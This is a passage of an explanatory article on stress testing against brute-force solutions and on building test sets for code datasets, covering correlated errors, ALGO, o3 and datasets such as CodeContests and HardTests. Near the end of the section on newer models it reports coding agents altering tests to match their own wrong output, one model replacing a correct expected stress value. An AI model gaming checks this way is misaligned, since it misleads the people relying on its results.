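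For this reason, contestants do a separate timing run at the maximum size, using only the optimized solution because they don't need an expected output. It makes sense to try several input shapes, such as a random tree, a chain and a star (every node attached to the root), or lists of random, sorted and all-equal numbers. The run also exposes crashes that depend on size. By default, Python stops a program when function calls are nested about 1,000 deep, so a recursive walk down a chain of 200,000 nodes will crash.

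He and colleagues automated the search for difficult shapes. They asked a language model to describe flawed solutions to a problem, including brute-force ones, and situations in which those would fail or run out of time. The model then wrote a generator for each situation, and they ran each generator ten times. To measure the effect, they compared precision, the share of passing programs that are in fact correct, for three sets of tests:

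| Tests | Programs by a small language model | Programs by people |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs the model wrote directly, typically small | 42.4% | 62.7% |
| The same plus inputs from random generators | 64.7% | 76.8% |
| The same plus inputs aimed at flawed solutions | 79.2% | 79.1% |

Averaged over four levels of difficulty, the aimed inputs raised precision by 14.5 percentage points for the model's programs but by only 2.3 for those written by people. He et al. think that less skilled programmers are more likely to write programs that are correct but slow, which would explain at least part of the difference.

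### Inputs that random generators almost never produce

Even among small inputs, a generator can make some kinds extremely rare. Suppose a program handles equal numbers wrongly. If the generator draws five numbers from 1 to a billion, the chance that any two are equal is about 1 in 100 million. If it draws them from 1 to 5, the chance is 96%. Small values are therefore as useful as short lists, although catching overflow requires large values. A contestant can test both small and large values by having the generator choose a range at random for each test.

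Small values don't help much when a bug appears only on inputs with a particular structure. Only about one in 3.6 million random orders of ten different numbers is sorted, so the generator should sort some lists on purpose to catch programs that fail on them. It can also make lists of equal numbers, or sorted lists with two numbers swapped.

For some problems, random inputs are rarely valid. In the experiment by Marinov and colleagues, the fields of a search tree with up to three nodes could be filled in 1,769,472 ways, but these gave only 15 different valid trees. Generating inputs blindly and rejecting the bad ones with a validator would waste nearly all the work. It is better to build valid inputs directly, for example by inserting random numbers one at a time into an empty search tree.

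### Answers that are nearly always "No"

Problems with a yes-or-no answer can make a stress test look far more thorough than it is. Suppose the generator for Backspace picks six random letters for s and four for t from the full alphabet. The answer is "Yes" in about one case in 94,000, so a program that always prints "No" would have a 99% chance of passing 1,000 tests.

If the letters are only "a" and "b", the answer is "Yes" in 3 cases out of 16. For longer strings this share falls again, so it is safer to build some inputs with a known answer. This generator picks a random s, types it with random Backspaces, and uses whatever is left as t:

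```python
def generate_yes(rng):
    n = rng.randint(1, 8)
    s = [rng.choice("ab") for _ in range(n)]
    t = []
    for letter in s:
        if rng.random() < 0.7:
            t.append(letter)
        elif t:
            t.pop()
    return "".join(s), "".join(t)
```

The answer is always "Yes" because the generator typed t itself. If t is empty, the generator has to try again. Changing one letter of t often gives a "No" that is close to a "Yes", which is more likely to expose a mistake than two unrelated strings.

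He and colleagues did this for a whole dataset. For each problem with a few possible kinds of answer, a language model listed the kinds and wrote a separate generator for each. They ran each generator ten times. A simpler check for a contestant is to count how often the brute-force solution prints each answer. If it printed "No" in 998 of 1,000 tests, the loop has tested the "Yes" case only twice.

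A dataset builder can use all of these generators, but if the only oracle is a brute-force solution, it will be too slow to produce expected outputs for the largest inputs. The builder can still use those inputs to reject programs that exceed the time limit, but a program that quickly prints a wrong answer will pass.

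## How far a brute-force solution can be trusted, above all one written by a model

Even on small inputs, the expected output is only as reliable as the program that computed it. A contestant usually notices a wrong brute-force solution, because the loop stops when the two programs disagree, typically on a short input whose answer the contestant can work out by hand. Nobody checks every stored test in a training dataset this way, and the brute-force solution behind those tests may come from a language model.

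### What agreement proves

If a problem has one right answer and the two programs' outputs match, either both outputs are right or both are wrong. In the largest-sum problem, two unrelated bugs will seldom produce the same wrong number. In Backspace the only outputs are "Yes" and "No", so two programs that both answer a question wrongly always give the same answer.

The likeliest cause of a shared error is a misreading of the problem statement by someone who then writes both programs. Suppose a contestant overlooks the word "non-empty" in the largest-sum problem. The optimized solution starts `best` at 0, as before, and the brute-force solution now counts the empty run as well:

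```python
def brute(a):
    sums = [0]        # the empty run
    for i in range(len(a)):
        for j in range(i, len(a)):
            sums.append(sum(a[i:j+1]))
    return max(sums)
```

Both programs print 0 for [−2] and agree on every other list, so testing all 780 lists of up to four small numbers would find no mismatch.

The sample tests offer some protection because the problem setter wrote them, so it makes sense to run the brute-force solution on them first. In Backspace, a contestant might think that pressing Backspace only skips a letter, without deleting an earlier one. Under that reading, "ababa" could become "bb". The sample includes this case with the answer "No", so it exposes the misreading. For the largest-sum problem, a sample exposes the mistake about empty runs only if it includes a list of negative numbers.

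Shared errors can matter more than the error rate of either program. Suppose a model attempts 100 problems and writes a wrong optimized solution for 30 of them and a wrong brute-force solution for 10. If the errors are unrelated, both programs are right for 63 problems and both are wrong for 3. Even if one of those three wrong pairs agrees on every test, only 1 agreeing pair in 64 is wrong. Now suppose all ten wrong brute-force solutions misread the problem, and the optimized solutions for those problems misread it in the same way. Both programs are then right for 70 problems and agree on wrong answers for 10, so 10 agreeing pairs in 80 are wrong, which is eight times the earlier share even though neither error rate has changed.

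### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Engineers of safety-critical systems faced the same question in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority output. The Airbus A310 used two versions to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if the versions disagreed for too long.

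Some engineers also argued that a second version would make testing cheaper by serving as a pseudo-oracle. This works only if separately written programs rarely fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. Each program reads up to 100 radar points and determines whether to launch an interceptor missile. It checks fifteen conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and produces 241 true-or-false values.

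Every student received 15 worked examples. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have removed the same errors from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of another program, which had already been through several million tests.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and the worst failed on 9,656. To find out how often programs should fail together by chance, let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which program i fails. If failures are independent, the probability that no program fails on an input is

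P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇)

and the probability that exactly one fails is

P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)]

If the programs failed independently, two or more would fail on the same input with probability 1 − P₀ − P₁, where P₀ is the probability that none fail and P₁ the probability that exactly one does. With the measured failure rates, this gives about 127 inputs in a million, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The actual number was 1,255, about 100 standard deviations higher. Eight programs failed at once on each of two inputs. By the published counts, about one failure in five happened on an input where at least one other program also failed, compared with about one in 75 if failures were independent.

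Roughly half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lie on a straight line. One way is to check whether the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot one of these two cases. One of the resulting programs failed on 231 inputs and another on 37, all of them among the 231.

Programs with the same mistake can fail on different inputs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different result when the comparison has limited precision. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made more than one program fail on only eight inputs.

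Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different people to the same mistakes. They did not think the shared errors in this case came from an unclear specification, as people often suspect, because they had revised the specification after an earlier experiment revealed its ambiguities.

These numbers can't be used directly as an error rate for stress tests. Knight and Leveson counted every input on which two programs failed, even if their wrong outputs differed, and a stress test would detect such a difference. A brute-force solution also uses a simpler method than the optimized one, so it avoids many of the difficult steps where people make the same mistakes. But the 27 programs each had a different author, while a contestant usually writes both solutions.

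Coding agents, language models that can write, run and correct programs, also make the same mistakes as one another. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 69 combinations of agent system, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those never failed on the million inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, whereas about 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently.

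Changing the language did not help much. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Many programs had made the same mistake in geometry. The specification requires the program to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, so it needs the smallest circle that contains them. Agents often calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13.

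A majority vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Part of this improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all the failures. Without it, the average program failed 173 times. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, because a vote can't correct an error that two of the three programs share.

### ALGO and exhaustive search on request

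Language models make brute-force solutions easy to produce, but these would be of little use if the models got them wrong as often as optimized ones. In *ALGO*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared how often an early version of ChatGPT got each kind right. They asked it to solve each problem efficiently, and separately to ignore the time limit and use the most straightforward method. In both cases, they counted a program as a success if its outputs were correct, even if it was slow.

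| Problems | Right when asked for a brute-force solution | Right when asked for an efficient solution |
|---|---|---|
| LeetCode | 88.5% | 41.2% |
| CodeContests | 72.0% | 7.9% |
| HumanEval | 70.1% | 72.5% |

The 35 LeetCode problems were recent interview-practice questions, and the 165 CodeContests problems came from Codeforces. HumanEval consists of short functions with descriptions that already specify what to do, so there was no algorithm to discover and the instruction made hardly any difference.

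ALGO uses this gap to check efficient solutions:

1. A prompt gives the model the problem and tells it to search exhaustively, going through every combination of the relevant variables. The instructions are the same for every problem.
2. The model writes a brute-force solution and runs it on the sample tests. If it fails, the model tries again.
3. The model writes a generator and a validator. Each input variable has a length of at most 10.
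4. The brute-force solution computes the expected outputs. ALGO drops any input on which it runs out of time or nests its function calls too deeply.
5. A program that is meant to be efficient runs on the same inputs. If an output differs, the failing input can go back to the model that wrote the program.

In one of the LeetCode problems, cars must be divided among mechanics who work at the same time, so that the total time is as short as possible. A mechanic of rank r needs r × n² minutes to repair n cars. With ten cars and mechanics of ranks 4, 2, 3 and 1, the brute-force solution tries every division and finds a minimum of 16 minutes. There are only 286 divisions here, but the number grows very quickly with more cars and mechanics. An efficient solution uses binary search to find the time, counting how many cars the mechanics could repair within each time it tries. On this input, ALGO accepted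 a program of that kind and rejected a faster but incorrect one that assigned cars to one mechanic after another.

He and colleagues give an example with a newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which failed to solve an AtCoder card puzzle directly. Its brute-force solution was too slow for the puzzle's limit of 200,000 cards, but all its outputs were correct for up to ten cards.

The 72% for CodeContests means that the brute-force solutions were wrong for about 46 of the 165 problems, even though ALGO kept sampling until a solution passed the sample tests.

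ALGO's tests look much better when measured by agreement with the official judge, but high agreement is easy to achieve if nearly all the programs are wrong, because a wrong oracle usually rejects them too. On CodeContests, the tests' verdicts matched the judge's 94.78% of the time, compared with 57.39% for the sample tests alone. ChatGPT's first submission solved only 4.4% of the CodeContests problems. If 4.4% of the programs were correct, tests that rejected every program would match the judge 95.6% of the time.

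On LeetCode, where more of the brute-force solutions were right, agreement rose only from 68.57% to 74.29%. Matching verdicts on 24 and then 26 out of 35 would give these percentages, so the improvement may be just two verdicts.

ALGO's tests improved the choice of which program to submit, which is better evidence that they were useful. Zhang and colleagues had ChatGPT write 20 programs for each CodeContests problem and used different sets of tests to choose one. The chosen program was correct for 4.4% of the problems with the sample tests, 6.8% with tests that ChatGPT had written directly, and 12.0% with ALGO's tests. A wrong brute-force solution does limited damage here. If it makes every program fail, the choice for that problem is no better than random, but the other problems are unaffected. In reinforcement learning, the same tests would give every correct program for that problem a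 reward of 0.

Using more than 30 tests per problem brought little improvement. A program that passes 30 tests may still have a bug that appears on as many as 10% of the generator's inputs, so in principle extra tests should catch more. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the quality of the brute-force solution and the range of the inputs limited the improvement. Extra tests of the same kind cannot correct a wrong brute-force solution or expose a bug that appears only on lists longer than ten.

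### Models that stress-test their own solutions

In ALGO, researchers designed the procedure and the model wrote the programs. OpenAI's o3 learned to stress-test its own solutions during reinforcement learning, without such a procedure. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI's report on the model, reports that when an answer was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a simple brute-force solution and compared its outputs with the optimized solution's.

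The report prints one of these tests. The problem takes a string s, a number m and a position k. For each length n from 1 to 4, and each m from 1 to n, the code makes a random string of n letters, each "a" or "b". The brute-force solution lists all the answers for that string and m in order. The code then runs the optimized solution for the first position in the list, one near the middle and the last, and compares each answer with the list. If it finds a difference, it prints the input and both outputs and stops. In the published run, all the tests passed.

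Contestants use this same loop on the same kind of tiny input, but this test covers rather little. It tries only ten strings, with at most 30 comparisons in total, and because the seed is fixed, running it again repeats the same strings. Only 98 combinations of a string and an m are possible within these limits, so o3 could easily have tested them all. Strings of at most four letters also can't reveal bugs that need a longer string.

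An earlier OpenAI system, o1-ioi, relied on a selection method that people had built for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. Each problem in it has several subtasks, which earn points separately. For every subtask, the system generated 10,000 programs and then chose which to submit as follows:

1. The model wrote generators, which produced 256 random inputs, and several validators. An input counted as valid if at least 75% of the validators accepted it.
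2. The system ran the programs on these inputs and grouped those whose outputs matched on all of them.
3. It scored the programs using a learned estimate of their quality, their errors on the generated inputs and their failures on the public tests. A group's score was the average of its programs' scores, minus a penalty for each program already submitted from it.
4. It submitted up to 50 programs, the limit for human contestants, starting with the hardest subtasks.

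All the programs in a group gave the same outputs, but they came from the same model and could share a mistake. The method did not use a simpler program as a more trusted reference. It still scored 213 points, much better than the 156 that 50 programs chosen at random would have scored on average.

| | o1-ioi | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs generated | 10,000 per subtask | 1,024 per problem |
| Choice of 50 to submit | Groups and scores, as above | The 50 with the most computation behind them |
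| IOI 2024, out of 600 points | 213 | 395.64 |
| Codeforces rating | 2214 | 2724 |

A gold medal required about 360 points. OpenAI concluded that o3's learned strategies, including this self-check, were good enough to replace the hand-built selection. The stress test's contribution is unclear, because o3 had also received more training and the report does not compare it with a version that could not check itself.

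Results for a later OpenAI model, o4-mini, give a rough idea of how much running code helps. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) puts its Codeforces rating without tools at 1793 with one attempt per problem and 2334 with ten. OpenAI's figure, with tools and several attempts, was about 2700. Some of the difference comes from stress testing against brute-force solutions. But the model also used its tools to look for patterns in small cases and to fix compilation errors, which were unusually common without tools.

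Stress testing can also help a model repair someone else's program. Parvez, Imran and Pallab (2026), in *DEPRO*, first asked GPT-5 to correct 100 rejected Codeforces submissions. It needed 1.8 attempts on average, while the people who wrote them had needed 3.68, and it did better when it was given a failing test. Their system, DePro, produces such tests automatically. GPT-5 writes a brute-force solution, a loop compares it with the faulty program, and the model receives the first failing input and both outputs. This repeats for up to eight rounds.

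In the final experiment, DePro repaired all 13 submissions, which came from six problems. It needed 64% fewer attempts than GPT-5 without stress testing and took 6.5 minutes per problem on average. The improvement is probably smaller than it looks, because Parvez and colleagues had chosen submissions that took the model four attempts on average the first time, more than twice its usual number. A second try would probably have gone better anyway.

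### Several brute-force solutions and a vote

A model can write several brute-force solutions, since any one of them may be wrong. In *No Stress No Gain*, a 2025 workshop paper, Singh, Bhowmick and colleagues used several to filter programs written by two OpenAI models, o1-mini and o3-mini. On 307 problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, their method solved up to 246, 17 more than self-consistency, the usual method of generating many answers and taking the most common one. Self-consistency picks a wrong answer when most of a model's optimized solutions make the same mistake. A brute-force solution without that mistake can expose it.

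*CP-AGENT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model writes 16 brute-force solutions, and a test enters the set only if at least nine of them give the same output. The system starts from at most 32 generated inputs per problem.

Suppose that each of the 16 brute-force solutions is right with a probability of 72%, as in ALGO, and that their errors are independent. Nine or more are then wrong only 1.6% of the time, and they would also have to produce the same wrong output to win the vote. But one model wrote all 16 programs from the same problem statement, so their errors may be correlated. In the extreme case, all 16 are right for 72% of the problems and make the same mistake on the rest. The vote is then always unanimous, but wrong for 28% of the problems.

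In Wang and colleagues' own check, the generated tests still made serious errors. The check used 117 programs that had passed the public tests, of which the official judge accepted 66 and rejected 51. The generated tests passed 11 of the 51 wrong programs (a false positive rate of 22%) and rejected 19 of the 66 correct ones (a false negative rate of 29%). Correct programs made up 56% of the original 117 and 81% of those that passed the generated tests. Wrong majority outputs may explain many of the false negatives, but invalid inputs and problems with several right answers can also cause them.

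The system caught 74.5% of the wrong programs with 15 tests per problem and 78.4% with all the tests, so the number of tests was again not the main limit.

With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the system produced at least one usable test for only 39.5% of the problems. With the newer models Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2, it did so for 68.3% and 70.1%. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to better brute-force solutions.

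The whole system raised the number of problems that DeepSeek-V3.2 solved from 43 to 81 out of 167, but little of this gain came from the brute-force solutions. Running each program on the public tests and returning the failures to the model accounted for 30 of the 38 extra problems. Adding the generated tests to the nearly complete system raised the number solved by only three, and the cost per problem from 2.7 to 4.3 cents.

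### How often newer models get it wrong

ALGO's 28% comes from a 2023 model, and models have become far better at programming since then. Few studies have directly measured newer models' brute-force solutions, so most of the evidence is indirect.

DePro succeeded on all six of its problems, so GPT-5's brute-force solutions were at least good enough to guide the repairs. But with only six problems, the result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 39% at 95% confidence. Parvez and colleagues say a key limitation of their method is that it depends on a correct brute-force solution, especially for complex problems.

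*AutoCode* (2025), a system that invents new contest problems, kept only problems on which a model's optimized and brute-force solutions agreed. This raised the share of optimized solutions that were correct from 86% to 94%. The remaining 6% passed the comparison despite being wrong, either because the brute-force solution shared the error or because the tests did not expose it.

Shared errors also occur when agents check their own work outside programming contests. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 failed attempts at finite element analysis, a method used to calculate, for example, the stresses in a structure. In 71 of them (28.5%), the program and the agent's own reference calculation shared an error or an assumption that the agent had never checked. Because the sample contains only failures, it does not show how often such errors occur overall.

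In another 30 cases, the agent changed the test, or its interpretation of the result, to explain away a difference. The model Kimi K3, for example, replaced a correct expected value for a stress with a calculation that matched its own wrong output. An agent could do the same in a programming contest by editing the brute-force solution until it agreed with the optimized one. A contestant or dataset builder can prevent this by having the model write the brute-force solution first, from the problem statement alone, and then blocking changes to it. If the outputs differ, someone has to work out the answer independently before deciding which program to correct.

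## Building tests from accepted human solutions

For many problems, a dataset builder can use accepted solutions as the oracle instead of a brute-force solution, because contest sites keep submitted programs along with the judge's verdicts. The training problems in CodeContests have roughly 330 correct submissions each on average, including about 130 each in C++ and Python.

An accepted solution is fast enough for the largest input the problem allows, because otherwise the judge would have rejected it. The test inputs therefore don't have to be small, since the solution can supply the expected output even for a list of 200,000 numbers. Tests this large catch slow programs and bugs in code that runs only on large inputs.

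Accepted solutions can still be wrong, because the official tests may have missed a bug. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes a Codeforces submission that passed every official test but outputs 2 instead of 3 on an input that the paper's system generated. Most builders therefore run several accepted solutions on each input and compare the outputs. If the outputs differ, the builder assumes that the programs are right and discards the input, whereas a contestant running a stress test would suspect one of the programs.

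### Mutating existing tests

CodeContests, released in 2022, used this method on more than 13,000 problems. Li and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They collected the sample tests and whatever hidden tests Codeforces displayed after each contest. Because of the cutoff at about 400 characters, they got only the short ones in full.
2. They made new inputs by mutation, which means changing existing inputs at random. They raised or lowered integers, swapped or replaced characters in strings, and flipped bits in binary inputs.
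3. They ran 30 correct solutions on each new input and kept it only if all 30 gave the same output.
4. They stopped at 200 new tests per problem or after 10 hours of processor time.
5. In the validation and test sets, which measure how good a model is, they kept only problems with at least five hidden or generated tests that led to at least two different outputs.

Without the last rule, a program that always prints "No" could pass a problem whose tests all have the answer "No". The rule is easy to meet, since four tests with the answer "No" and one with "Yes" are enough. It also did not apply to the training problems, where a program that always prints the same answer could still pass.

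| Part of the dataset | Problems | Sample tests per problem | Hidden tests per problem | Mutated tests per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 13,328 | 2.0 | 14.8 | 79.1 |
| Validation | 117 | 1.5 | 12.9 | 190.0 |
| Test | 165 | 1.7 | 9.4 | 192.7 |

Li and colleagues report that 6.3% of problems fell short of 200 new tests because of complex input formats. This figure cannot include the training problems, because they average 79 mutated tests each, so at least 60% of them must have fallen short.

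Mutation also keeps the inputs short. It can change the numbers in a list of five, but none of the changes Li and colleagues describe would turn it into a list of 200,000. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, selected 1,000 of these problems for training, and the median mutated test had only 31 characters, input and output combined. The accepted solutions could have handled far larger inputs, but mutation did not produce them, which helps explain why many slow programs pass these tests.

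### Agreement on invalid inputs

All accepted solutions should give right answers on valid inputs. They can also produce the same output on an invalid input, which may have no right answer.

Suppose the largest-sum problem guaranteed that at least one number in the list is positive. A program could then start `best` at either 0 or the first number and be correct. If a mutation turns [1, −3] into [−1, −3], the input violates that guarantee. A program that starts at 0 prints 0, while one that starts at the first number prints −1. If all 30 accepted solutions start at 0, the test enters the dataset with 0 as its expected output, and every correct program that starts at the first number fails.

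The risk depends on how common each kind of program is. If half of the accepted solutions start at 0, the chance that 30 randomly chosen ones all agree is about 2 in a billion. If 95% of them start at 0, the chance is 21%. Requiring all 30 to agree therefore removes nearly every input that divides the programs evenly, but keeps many inputs on which only a small minority of programs give a different output. A model that tends to write programs like the minority's will then repeatedly fail a problem it has solved.

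Mutation can easily violate a problem's input guarantees because it ignores what the numbers mean. If the first number in the input gives the length of the list, changing it from 5 to 4 leaves one number too many. A C++ program that reads four numbers ignores the last one, while a Python program that reads the whole line may include it. Wang and colleagues give the example of a problem where tasks must be ordered so that each comes after those it depends on. If a mutation makes two tasks depend on each other, no such order exists.

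A language model wrote a validator for each problem to check for invalid inputs in CodeContests. Of the 1.18 million tests checked, about 0.79 million (67.1%) passed.

This is only a rough estimate of how many mutated inputs are valid. The mutated tests in the table above add up to about 1.11 million, so the 1.18 million probably include official tests, which should nearly all be valid. If so, the valid share of mutated tests alone is below 67.1%. But the estimate could also be too low, because a validator can be too strict. The one that Wang and colleagues print requires exact spaces and line breaks, so it would reject a test with a stray space that most programs ignore.

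Invalid inputs do less harm when they aren't used to grade programs. AlphaCode used a separate model to write inputs for new problems, then grouped its own programs by their outputs on those inputs to avoid submitting several equivalent ones. Li and colleagues note that even invalid inputs can help, because two programs may still behave differently on them.

### Generators and validators in CodeContests+

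CodeContests+ replaces all the old tests. Wang and colleagues first removed 1,920 of the 13,610 problems, including those with no correct submission and those whose statements did not give the size of the input. For each remaining problem, a language model reads the statement, lists the limits, considers which mistakes contestants are likely to make, and writes a generator.

The model also writes about 20 commands that run the generator with different settings. One of the published examples is for a Codeforces problem about a garden, a grid of at most 200 squares with up to 1,000 flowers on each. The program has to connect up to seven important squares with concrete while destroying as few flowers as possible. This command makes a grid of the largest size and puts important squares in all four corners:

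```bash
./gen -n 10 -m 20 -k 7 -type corners
```

Other commands make a single row or column, or put 1,000 flowers on every square. The generator uses testlib, so adding a meaningless label to a command produces a new test. Running each command once gives 25 tests per problem on average, and running each with five seeds gives 98.

A second agent, also based on a language model, writes the validator. If an input breaks a limit, the validator reports which limit and, where possible, which line. The first agent uses this report to correct the generator or the commands. Validation and correction repeat until every input passes.

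The validator may be wrong, so the system runs it on the sample inputs from the problem statement. If it rejects one, the agent receives the error and revises the validator. This catches validators that are too strict, but it can't reveal a missing check, because a valid sample passes with or without it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no automatic way to find constraints that the agent overlooked.

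Their published validator has this weakness. It belongs to a problem about colouring maps, in which an input contains at most 35 maps and the countries on a map are polygons that must not overlap. The validator never counts the maps, so it would accept an input with 100 of them. It detects overlaps by checking for borders that cross and for corners of one country strictly inside another, so it would also accept two identical countries lying exactly on top of each other. A builder could look for such gaps by writing inputs that each break one limit and checking that the validator rejects them all.

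Human setters make similar mistakes. Wang and colleagues mention that Problem J at the 2007 ICPC World Finals had an incorrect test.

The expected outputs come from what the paper calls the ground truth solution. The paper does not describe comparing several solutions, so an accepted solution with a bug, like the one that printed 2 instead of 3, could put wrong outputs into the dataset without anyone noticing.

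### Four kinds of input in HardTests

HardTests, the dataset that He and colleagues built, combines validators with a comparison of several solutions. It started from 32,500 problems that had at least one supposedly correct solution. GPT-4o supplied four kinds of input, though no single problem received more than three of them:

- **Short inputs**: The model writes 10 inputs directly, modelled on the samples and no longer than 300 characters.
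- **Random inputs**: A generator that covers the permitted ranges runs 20 times.
- **Inputs for each kind of answer**: For a problem with answers such as "Yes" and "No", 10 inputs for each answer take the place of the random ones.
- **Inputs aimed at flawed solutions**: There are 10 for each situation in which a wrong or slow program is likely to fail.

Backspace would get 10 short inputs and another 20 for its two possible answers. If the model thought of three situations in which programs might fail, 30 more inputs would bring the total to 60.

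The instructions tell the model to pay particular attention to any guarantees in the problem statement. In one example, the statement guarantees that a set of sticks cannot form a polygon, which means that the longest stick is at least as long as all the others combined. Random lengths almost never have this property when there are many sticks, so the generator chooses the longest stick first and divides a total of at most that length among the rest. The validator only has to check that the shorter sticks add up to no more than the longest.

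Some promises are much harder to check. In another example, a list was, according to the statement, calculated from a hidden ordering of the numbers from 1 to n, and the task is to find that ordering. A validator would have to solve the problem to check this promise. Under the instructions, the model may leave out such checks as long as the generator starts from a real ordering and calculates the list from it.

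A published generator shows why validators are useful, and that an invalid input is not always harmful. The task is to find how many multiplications by 2 or 3 turn a number n into a number m, where both are at most 500 million. The generator picks n from 1 to 100 million and multiplies it up to 20 times. It checks the limit only after each multiplication, so it often stops with an m that is too large, which makes about 88% of its inputs invalid.

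Comparing accepted solutions would rarely reveal this mistake. The generator never makes m larger than 1.5 billion, which fits in the usual integer type, so most accepted solutions would still give the right answer. A validator that enforces the limit would reject the inputs that exceed it, leaving only about one of the ten on average.

To get the expected outputs, the system runs up to eight human solutions on all the inputs, preferring solutions from more reliable sources. It looks for two whose outputs are equivalent on more than 90% of the inputs (at least 46 of 50, for example), and uses the outputs on which they agree. This tolerance lets the builder keep a problem that has a few bad inputs. However, the rule offers little protection if two solutions share a bug, because the others don't have to agree with them.

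The process produced tests for 81.9% of the problems, at an average cost of 23 cents each. He and colleagues give three main reasons for the failures:

| Reason | Share of all problems |
|---|---|
| All the supposedly correct solutions were wrong | 6.62% |
| The solutions did not agree sufficiently | 5.85% |
| No generated input was valid | 3.72% |

So the most common problem was the oracle, not the inputs. He and colleagues had collected the solutions from five sources, including older datasets, and the official judge may not have accepted every program labeled "correct" in such a collection.

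### Two solutions instead of a validator

In *Klear-CodeTest*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used no validators and judged the inputs, too, by whether solutions agreed. They started from 28,315 problems, each with at least two solutions that passed the existing tests.

The language model receives the problem statement and an accepted solution. It works out how the running time grows with the input, identifies which brute-force solutions would be too slow, and writes generators for 80 regular inputs and 20 extreme ones. The instructions include examples of difficult inputs, such as chains and stars for trees, strings made up only of the letter "a", and powers of two for problems about prime factors.

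Two accepted solutions then run on each input within the problem's time and memory limits. If their outputs are identical, the test enters the dataset. If they differ, or a program exceeds a limit, the model receives the error and revises the generator, up to three times. Two rounds of revision were enough for around 80% of the problems. The dataset has 27,965 problems, with an average of 86 tests each.

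Fu and colleagues argue that checking the limits is not enough, because correct solutions can give different outputs on valid inputs when a problem has several right answers or when programs round decimal numbers differently. They are right that a validator would not remove such inputs. But two solutions can also easily agree on an invalid input. In the example with the promise of a positive number, two randomly chosen solutions agree on [−1, −3] half the time if both kinds of program are equally common, and 90.5% of the time if one kind makes up 95%.

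Running the solutions under the official limits catches some invalid inputs. A list ten times longer than permitted will often make a program crash or run out of time. Inputs that are too small are harder to catch, and the instructions for extreme inputs suggest trees with no nodes. Even if a problem guarantees at least one node, two accepted solutions might both print 0 for an empty tree. The test would then stay in the dataset, and a correct program that crashes on an empty tree would fail it.

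### Using rejected solutions as well

Contest sites also keep rejected submissions, which can show whether new tests catch wrong programs. Chambon and colleagues used both accepted and rejected submissions to build DMC-Optim, a dataset for training models to write programs that are fast as well as correct. They began with 12,275 CodeContests problems, kept those with both correct and incorrect Python solutions, and reran the solutions on the original tests to confirm the labels. This left 3,928 problems.

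The language model writes only the inputs, and the human solutions supply all the outputs:

1. The model gets the problem statement and one correct solution, and writes a generator. It makes ten separate attempts per problem.
2. Each generator produces 15 inputs: five edge cases, five small inputs and five similar to the samples.
3. Up to ten correct solutions run on these inputs. The 15 tests survive only if at least two solutions give exactly the same output on every one of them.
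4. One of the agreeing solutions runs on the finished tests again, as a final check.

About 73% of the attempts succeeded, and 90% of the problems got at least one set of tests, for a total of 430,215 tests. In a later round, Chambon and colleagues replaced the small inputs with large ones and added 352,740 tests. In the final training set, the tests from this round have a median length of 928 characters, compared with 36 for the earlier ones. Generators therefore make it possible to use the speed of accepted solutions, which mutation could not do.

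Chambon and colleagues examined a random sample of 300 problems to see what the new tests caught. For the 257 problems that had received tests, the mean false positive rate fell from 8.27% to 2.11%, and the number of problems with a rate above 5% fell from 81 to 27.

Adding tests can only lower the false positive rate or leave it unchanged, and a test that every program fails would lower it to zero. The share of correct solutions that pass therefore matters too. It fell from 99.99% to 89.98% overall, and by more than 50 percentage points for 20 problems.

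An accepted solution can fail a new test because the input is invalid or too large, because the problem has several right answers, or because the solution has a bug that the original tests missed. Chambon and colleagues found examples of each by hand. For one problem, the share of accepted solutions that passed fell by 7.3 percentage points because the new tests exposed bugs. For another, most of the accepted solutions ran out of time on the new inputs.

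They then cleaned up the dataset with fixed rules:

- **Tests**: They removed a new test if more than 20% of the correct solutions ran out of time on it, or if more than 40% crashed or gave a different output. To avoid losing too many tests, they capped the number that each rule could remove.
- **Solutions**: A correct solution that failed the remaining tests lost its label. So did an incorrect solution that passed them all.
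- **Problems**: They dropped a problem if fewer than five correct solutions remained, if more than 25% of them had lost their label, or if more than 5% of the incorrect solutions passed.

This step left 3,061 problems, and 2,723 of them ended up with both kinds of new tests. The fall from 8.27% to 2.11% comes from the raw tests, before any of this cleaning.

These rules in effect let the majority of solutions decide. If the correct solutions split evenly on the input [−1, −3], half of them fail whichever output the dataset stores, so the rules drop the test. If 95% of them print 0, the rules usually keep the test, and the other 5% lose their "correct" label even though they are correct.

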